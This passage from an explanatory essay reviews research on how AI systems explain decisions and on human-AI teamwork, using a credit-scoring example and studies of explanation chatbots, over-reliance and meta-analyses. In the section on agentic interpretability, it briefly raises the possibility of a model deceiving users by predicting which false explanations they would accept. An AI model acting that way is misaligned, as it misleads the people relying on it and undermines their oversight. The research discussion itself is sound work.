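Participants who explained more themselves tended to score higher on comprehension (Kendall's τ = 0.16). If two participants differed on both measures, the one who explained more would have the higher score about 58% of the time. The tutoring recordings show a similar link between students' complete answers and their grades. Putting something into words may help people learn it, but people who already understand a topic also have more to say about it. The researchers tested knowledge only after the conversation, so they can't separate the two. How much the model explained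 correlated almost equally with people's scores (τ = 0.17).

Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and is far behind current models, which may be better at timing their questions and using the answers. A repeat of the experiment with a newer model would need the comprehension test as well as the ratings, because only the ratings improved in this one.

### Correcting a specific misreading

A general instruction to monitor understanding doesn't specify which mistakes to look for. Xuan and colleagues had found specific mistakes in their nine interviews, and they built a chatbot called Explanation Navigator to correct them. They gave it notes on what each type of explanation is for, how a program produces it, and which conclusions it doesn't support, including the misreadings from the interviews.

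Suppose Alex is looking at his ICE curves and asks, "Which of these hurt me most?" The chatbot takes four steps:

1. It identifies what he wants to know, which is a ranking of the inputs by their effect on his score.
2. It compares this with its notes on ICE curves and finds that they can't provide a ranking.
3. It tells him so and gives the reason. Each curve shows how the score would respond if one input changed, not how much the present value contributed to the 31.
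4. It produces a feature importance chart, shows it while the curves stay on the screen, and explains why this chart can answer his question.

If the curves can answer the question, the chatbot answers it and skips the last two steps. The chatbot that failed in the interviews also found the right explanation for each question, but it never compared the question with the chart on the screen. The second step treats the question as a possible sign of a misreading. For example, someone who expects a ranking from ICE curves may already be reading one into their slopes.

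In the online experiment, 316 people studied either feature importance charts or ICE curves for two sample applicants. Some had only the chart and a short note on what it shows. Others had a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step, so it refuted the wrong inference but didn't give the right explanation. The rest had the full version. Everyone with either version had to ask at least five questions about each applicant.

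The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Chart and note | Refutation only | Refutation and the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions recognised, feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised, ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
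| Answerable questions right, feature importance | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

People learned to tell which questions the chart could answer and which it couldn't. If they had produced the results in the first two rows just by choosing "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on the questions the chart did answer. With the full chatbot, their scores on those questions rose by 12.8 points for feature importance and 13.4 for ICE curves. The paper's combined scores for all ten questions are less reliable, because two of the three for feature importance don't match the breakdown in the table (49.3% where the parts give about 44%, and 76.0% where they give about 72%).

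### Why refutation alone was not enough

Alex learns from refutation alone that he can't rank his inputs by the slope of a curve, but he still wants a ranking and has only the curves. When he has to name the two biggest influences from another set of curves on the test, his old method is still the only one he knows that produces an answer. If he has also seen a feature importance chart, he knows what a ranking looks like and where to get one, so he can more easily see that the curves don't contain it. Xuan and colleagues describe this as a contrast between the two explanations.

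Their account agrees with education research on misconceptions, which finds that refuting a belief works better when the text also explains the correct idea. Participants' ratings in the experiment also support this account. People who were only told that their readings of the feature importance chart were wrong rated the chart as less detailed than people who saw it without a chatbot, apparently because they had noticed a gap that nothing filled. The rating recovered among people who used the full chatbot.

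Extra time may account for part of the gain over the chart and note, since people with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others spent 10. Time explains little of the gap between the two chatbots, because people spent 7.4 minutes with the full version and 6.4 with the other, and asked both a similar number of questions.

No group in the experiment got the right explanation without the refutation, so the experiment can't show that telling people they are wrong is necessary. Seeing the second chart alone might have produced most of the improvement. The researchers relied on their interviews for this point, but the interviews provide too little evidence to settle it. The experiment also used a single credit task and mostly non-technical participants, and it tested them straight after the conversation. Even with the full chatbot, people failed to recognise about a third of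 the unanswerable questions about feature importance and two-fifths of those about ICE curves.

The requirement to ask at least ten questions probably matters as well. More than three-quarters of the questions people asked were ones the chart couldn't answer, and each gave the chatbot a chance to correct a misreading. Outside an experiment, Alex doesn't have to ask any questions. To catch his plan to take out more loans, the chatbot would have to ask what he intends to do, but Explanation Navigator only responds to questions.

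### When a conversation must end in understanding

Logicians have worked out conditions that guarantee this kind of repair will succeed. *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, by Luo, Studer and Dastani, models an explanation as a series of steps from premises to a claim. The explainee understands it if they already have a reason to accept every premise and every step. After hearing it, they mark each statement 1 if they can follow the explanation up to that point and 0 if they can't.

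Suppose Priya gives Alex this explanation:

- A: The bar compares your number of loans with other people's.
- B: A number can compare badly because it is too high or because it is too low.
- C: So the bar doesn't show which way to change it.

| A | B | C | What Priya learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Alex follows the whole explanation |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | He needs a reason to accept B, and she can't yet tell whether he would follow the step to C |
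| 1 | 1 | 0 | He accepts both premises but doesn't see why C follows from them |

Priya uses this feedback to choose what to say next. She rules out any explanation with a part she knows Alex can't accept. Of those left, she picks the one with the fewest parts she is unsure about. If several tie, she picks the one with the fewest steps. Like BLAH in 1980, she leaves out what the other person already knows, but she learns what Alex knows from his feedback instead of assuming it beforehand.

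Luo and colleagues prove that such a conversation ends with the explainee able to justify the claim, as long as the explainer knows an explanation that the explainee can understand. This condition can fail. Someone with only school mathematics, for example, may not know enough to understand any explanation of Tao's polynomials that gets as far as the counterexample.

The proof also assumes truthful feedback. An honest mistake does as much damage as a lie, because a wrong 1 leads the explainer to cross off the gap that needs attention. The model solves the problem of what to say next, but it depends on accurate feedback, which tutors and doctors struggle to get. A practical system could get more accurate feedback by asking Alex to apply each statement and working out the 1s and 0s from his answers.

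### Copying human explainers

Studying people is another way to decide what a system should be able to do. *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* (2026) analyses 35 conversations from the same kind of music and personality experiment as Berman's. The researchers rewrote the dialogue as it might have gone with a computer as the explainer, and listed 11 capabilities the computer would need. They single out two that designers have mostly neglected.

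One is explaining a prediction by a general rule. A human explainer might first say that people high in openness tend to like acoustic music, and then that the listener likes it. A system can do this easily when its model gives each input a fixed weight, as the one in the experiment did. A neural network may have no such rule to report. If a chatbot told Alex that a higher payment rate always raises the score, it would encourage the overgeneralisation that the interviewees made from his ICE curves.

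The other capability is noticing when a question rests on a false assumption. If Alex asks "How many more loans do I need?", answering with any number would confirm his mistaken belief that more loans would help. The explainers in the study sometimes pointed out such assumptions instead of answering. A system that did the same could catch a misreading without a separate comprehension check, if the explainee's question revealed it.

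These explainers were not always worth copying, though. One listener asked why they had scored low on openness, and the explainer replied that the listener didn't prefer loud, high-energy music. According to the model, they did. The listener said that none of the music had seemed loud, but then dropped the point, saying "but ok, I see". Another explainer linked a low score for neuroticism to not enjoying death metal, a factor the model didn't use. The researchers corrected false explanations when they rewrote the conversations, and would have the computer say that it can't answer when a question goes beyond what the model uses. They didn't test what the listeners had understood, so the list describes what explainers do without showing which parts work.

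### A model that learns about its user

Explanation Navigator corrects the reading of one chart, and its notes describe explanations rather than users. Been Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious approach in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. Over a long conversation, a language model would learn what the user knows and use this to decide what to explain next, so that the user understands the model better. They compare it to a teacher whose success depends on what the student comprehends. Alex's chatbot could then ask about his loans before he acted, because it would have a record of his earlier misreading.

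This proposal is untested, and Kim and colleagues see limits to it. Conversation may make explanations less complete, and the approach depends on the model cooperating. They consider it less suitable for high-stakes situations in which a model might deceive people. A model with accurate information about its user's beliefs could also predict which false explanations the user was likely to accept.

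They also expect such systems to be hard to evaluate, because each user's replies shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same one. The online experiment with Explanation Navigator partly avoided this problem by having all participants answer the same questions about new applicants after their different conversations. They answered without the chatbot and could choose "cannot tell".

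## What follows for teams of people and AI systems?

The people who tested Explanation Navigator only had to interpret charts. A loan officer like Priya, who uses the network's advice to decide on applications, also has to know when to overrule the network. If its score wrongly counts someone else's loan against Alex and she follows it, he loses his credit limit even if she can read the chart well.

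### What team members need from each other

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends Herbert Clark's account of conversation to teams such as surgeons and relay runners. In a joint activity, people intend to work together, and what each does depends on what the others do. In one example, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he drives behind Alice. If she turns down several side streets, he may think she is lost and stop following her. If he takes a wrong turn, she may think he now knows the way, and drive off.

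Alice and Bob need to predict each other, share enough common ground, and redirect each other when something changes. They also need an agreement, usually unspoken, to watch for losses of common ground and repair them. Klein and colleagues call this agreement the Basic Compact.

Priya similarly has to predict where the network tends to go wrong, notice when a particular score is wrong, and correct it in a way that lasts. Alex's feature importance chart may help her notice an error, but it doesn't show how often similar scores have been wrong or let her tell the network that one of the loans isn't his.

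A disagreement can show that team members have lost common ground without showing where. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an operator and a program watching an airspace together. The program proposes sending a friendly aircraft to identify an unknown plane, but the operator sends the aircraft on patrol. This order could have two explanations, which call for different repairs. The operator may not have noticed the unknown plane, in which case the program should point it out. Or the operator may know that other forces have already targeted the plane, and a program that has only the patrol order to go on might wrongly conclude that the plane is harmless.

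Pilots and air traffic controllers check understanding even when there is no sign of disagreement. When a controller tells a pilot to descend to six thousand feet, the pilot has to repeat the instruction, and the controller has to listen for errors. If the pilot says "five thousand", the controller can correct the number before the aircraft gets there. This procedure, called readback, makes compulsory a duty in the Basic Compact, under which partners send back their interpretation of a signal. Fear of looking slow or condescending discourages students and doctors from checking, but readback doesn't make anyone look that way because everyone has to do it.

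Readback, like repeating a telephone number, mainly shows that the listener heard correctly, and a busy controller can still miss a number that is read back wrong. After an explanation, it would be more useful for Priya to say what she is going to do about Alex's application than to repeat what she was told.

People working with a language model may check least when they most need to. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve picture puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, by text chat. One partner could see the finished pattern and gave instructions, while the other had to pick the right four of 24 pieces and put them in place. In half of the pairs, the partner giving instructions also saw the board after each move, and these pairs got significantly more puzzles exactly right.

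In earlier studies, human pairs without a shared view of the work made up for it by talking more and asking for more clarification. Pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 used no more words without the shared view, and they made fewer clarifications and repairs. In the chat logs, one participant placed a piece and asked "is that right?", but GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next step. Another participant told the model to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped trying to repair misunderstandings because their attempts had little lasting effect. They tested one model and no human pairs, so the comparison with people relies on the earlier studies. Still, a team without a shared view would probably benefit from a compulsory check, since neither partner made up for the missing view unprompted.

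### Do explanations make teams more accurate?

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in every study they listed, the AI was so much better than the people that it would have done better alone than the two did together. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy just by getting people to follow the AI more often.

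Studies with 1,626 people used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was highlighted words, and for the logic questions, it was a sentence or two written by a human expert.

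On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. When people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, they got 89% right, which is called complementary performance because the team did better than either alone. Adding highlights to explain the AI's answer gave 88%. In all three tasks, no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence.

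On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, opposite effects that the averages don't show. On book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could see most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

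A larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. An update by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, with AI agents doing almost all of the searching, reading and calculating. Both analyses measure effects by Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

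| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, the people or the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

An effect of +0.53 means that an average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people working alone. But the teams still did worse than the better partner, whether the person or the AI, would have done alone. Part of this shortfall may be statistical, because the teams are compared with the higher of two imprecise scores, which tends to be an overestimate. The 2026 figure in the bottom row comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone.

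In the 2024 analysis, whether people saw an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. Teams did better than either partner alone when the person was the better one (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

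| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to be good at deciding when to trust the AI. This agrees with the proof that complementary performance depends on task knowledge. For example, people who detect fake reviews only slightly better than chance have little basis for overruling the AI.

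In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching gain over the better of the two partners, the person or the AI. Explanations would produce this pattern if they mainly persuaded people to follow an AI that is better than they are, whether or not they understood it. But the analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways.

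### A written reason or a bare probability

An average over hundreds of experiments can't show what people do when the AI is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *The Persuasion Paradox* using recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one.

One of their experiments used visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. They divided 100 science and engineering students into five groups of 20 and gave everyone ten hard puzzles. The AI's answers, when students saw them, were right on six puzzles and wrong on four. In another experiment, they gave 80 students ten law school admission questions, and the AI again got six right and four wrong.

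| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Recovered when wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each candidate | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
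| Law questions | Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law questions | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of the AI's 80 wrong answers, while students who read an explanation recovered from 13. But the probabilities also led students to reject more of the AI's right answers, which offset 10 of the 17 extra correct answers. Out of 200 answers in each group, the students who saw probabilities got only 7 more right.

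The first version of the paper, from April 2026, concluded that written explanations "substantially suppress" recovery and reported a significant difference across the displays (p < .001). It gave the same test statistic, 50.55, for recovery and overall accuracy, which is very unlikely for two different measures. In August the researchers revised the paper and retitled it *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The recovery percentages are unchanged, but the difference across the displays is no longer significant (p = .055).

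With 20 students in a group and four wrong answers each, the experiment could easily miss a real difference, so the revision doesn't show that the displays work equally well. A written reason may still be worse than a probability for such puzzles, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the displays differed in more than format.

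On the law questions, the language model's explanations did best by every measure. Students who read them gave 48 more right answers out of 200 than students who saw only the AI's answer, and were more accurate than the AI, which got 60% right. Nobody answered these questions without help, so the experiment can't show whether the students did better than they would have alone. The recovery and accuracy tests share a statistic here too, so the significance of the recovery result is in doubt, but the gap in overall accuracy is large enough to take seriously.

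Cohen and colleagues conclude in the revised paper that no single form of support was consistently best, and they offer several possible reasons. Readers can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but they have to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. The probabilities also differed in quality. On the visual puzzles the model often spread them over several candidates, which showed students that the answer was uncertain, but on the law questions it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The researchers can't separate these reasons because the two experiments differed in all of these respects.

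Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of question but found that their explanations made people worse at catching the AI's errors. One of the researchers had written an argument for each wrong answer, in the style of the arguments for the right ones. When a language model generates an argument for its own wrong answer, the gaps may be easier to see than in arguments like these. If so, better-written explanations would also make errors harder to catch.

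### From feeling sure to relying too much

If nobody checks what Priya has understood, she may overestimate how well she understands the network and so follow it when it is wrong. This is plausible, and there is some evidence that explanations increase both people's confidence and their reliance. There is much less evidence that the feeling of understanding causes the reliance.

Cohen and colleagues also found a rise in confidence, though a smaller one than Hong and Roth saw in their volunteers. Cohen's team had 27 students answer each visual puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation.

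| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. Extra time may account for some of the rise in confidence, since everyone who looked at a puzzle a third time also had an explanation. Confidence in an answer also differs from feeling that one understands the system that suggested it.

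Explanations increased people's reliance on AI advice in several experiments. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations led participants to accept more wrong advice in two of three tasks. GPT-4o's reasons had the same effect in a study by Marusich and colleagues.

If a feeling of understanding connects the two, people should recover worst with the displays they think they understand best. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, they recovered best with those displays. The probabilities got the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust on the visual puzzles, and the language model's explanations did on the law questions. These results don't rule out the connection, because they compare a few group averages, and on the visual puzzles only the difference in clarity was significant. Gaole He and colleagues' conversational interface did raise trust and over-reliance together,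 but both could have had another cause.

An explanation could make people rely more on an AI system even if they don't feel they understand it. It gives them an argument when they have none, and accepting it takes less effort than working out an alternative. Correcting Priya's misreadings would help if she follows the network because she thinks she understands it, but not if she follows it to save time. To find out which reason applies, researchers could give all participants the same explanation, check and correct the understanding of half of them, and see whether that half accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanation Navigator's experiment came closest, but it tested how people read charts, not whether they followed the network's advice.

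### Explanations that people can check

Explanations helped people find errors when they could check every step themselves. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 American university students worked solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem concerns a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, or 5 feet by 10, so its area is 50 square feet. If a solution multiplied 60 inches by 120 and gave the answer as 7,200 square feet, anyone who remembers the length of a foot could find the unit error.

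Each student reviewed ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, and had to say which step was wrong. One group read ordinary text. The other groups got the same reasoning in interactive form, with coloured quantities, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps.

| Display | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
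| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The middle column is less informative than it looks, because nine out of ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. Finding the faulty step is a stricter test, since a student can't do it just by suspecting that a solution is wrong. All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

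Students with the diagram were also the fastest, at 58 seconds a problem compared with 65 for plain text, though this difference wasn't significant either. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, so some of these statistics must be wrong. The 19-point gap between the diagram and plain text is still substantial.

The interactive displays made the existing reasoning steps easier to follow and compare with the problem, without adding any new reasoning. Zhou and colleagues cite Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's argument that an explanation is useful only if it lets people verify the answer. The students could do the arithmetic themselves, so the displays met that condition. Alex's feature importance chart doesn't meet it for Priya, who has no way to check whether he will repay.

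### Understanding or tested reliability

One could object that teams don't need to understand much about their AI systems. Patients take medicines without knowing how they work, because other people have tested them. On this view, Priya needs to know how often the network is right and which cases she should decide herself, and tests and rules would be a better use of time than explaining individual scores.

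The experiments offer some support for this. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results by both standards, including the comparison with the better partner. Such designs were rare in the 2024 analysis, where only three of the 106 experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

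Cohen and colleagues also calculated how well a simple handover rule would have done on the visual puzzles. The rule uses the AI's answer when the AI's top candidate has a much higher probability than the next one, and otherwise uses the student's answer. It would have got 69.5% right, compared with 60.5% for the same students deciding for themselves and 60% for the AI alone. The students could see the probabilities but used them less well than the rule did. The researchers calculated this from answers they already had, and the rule might do worse with new students and puzzles.

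Clinicians seem to want something between an explanation of the model and a figure for its accuracy. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use a system's output and what to do about it. The clinicians' aim is closer to enabledness than to comprehension.

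The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, as recommended in the objection. But they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. Sixteen interviews in one country can't show how common this is, but they suggest that some clinicians already rely on other people's tests without clear rules for the cases that go wrong.

Whether a team needs explanations or tested reliability depends largely on whether the person can check the answer independently. Students could check a step of arithmetic or an argument in a law question, and explanations that set out the reasoning helped them catch errors. A rule that used the model's probabilities to decide when to hand over would have done badly on the law questions, because the model often gave wrong answers a high probability.

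The people who judged hotel reviews had almost no way to check the answer. Priya won't know for years whether Alex repays his loan, and if the company refuses him, she will never know whether he would have. An explanation in these cases may persuade her without giving her anything to test, so error rates and a handover rule are more useful to her. Passing doubtful cases to her helps only if she is right about them more often than the network, which the company can find out by testing her too.

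Many professionals can check some of an AI system's answers but not others. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), an AI system's advice sometimes misled the specialists who used it, but all of them benefited overall.

A person can also verify part of a decision without verifying all of it. Nobody can check in advance whether Alex will repay, but Alex knows how many loans he has. Testing the network on thousands of past applicants would not reveal that one of the loans on his record belongs to someone else. The feature importance chart could lead him to the error if he reads the longest bar as a reason to check his record rather than as advice to borrow more. The company could give Priya the error rate for scores like his and ask Alex whether the number of loans on his record is correct.
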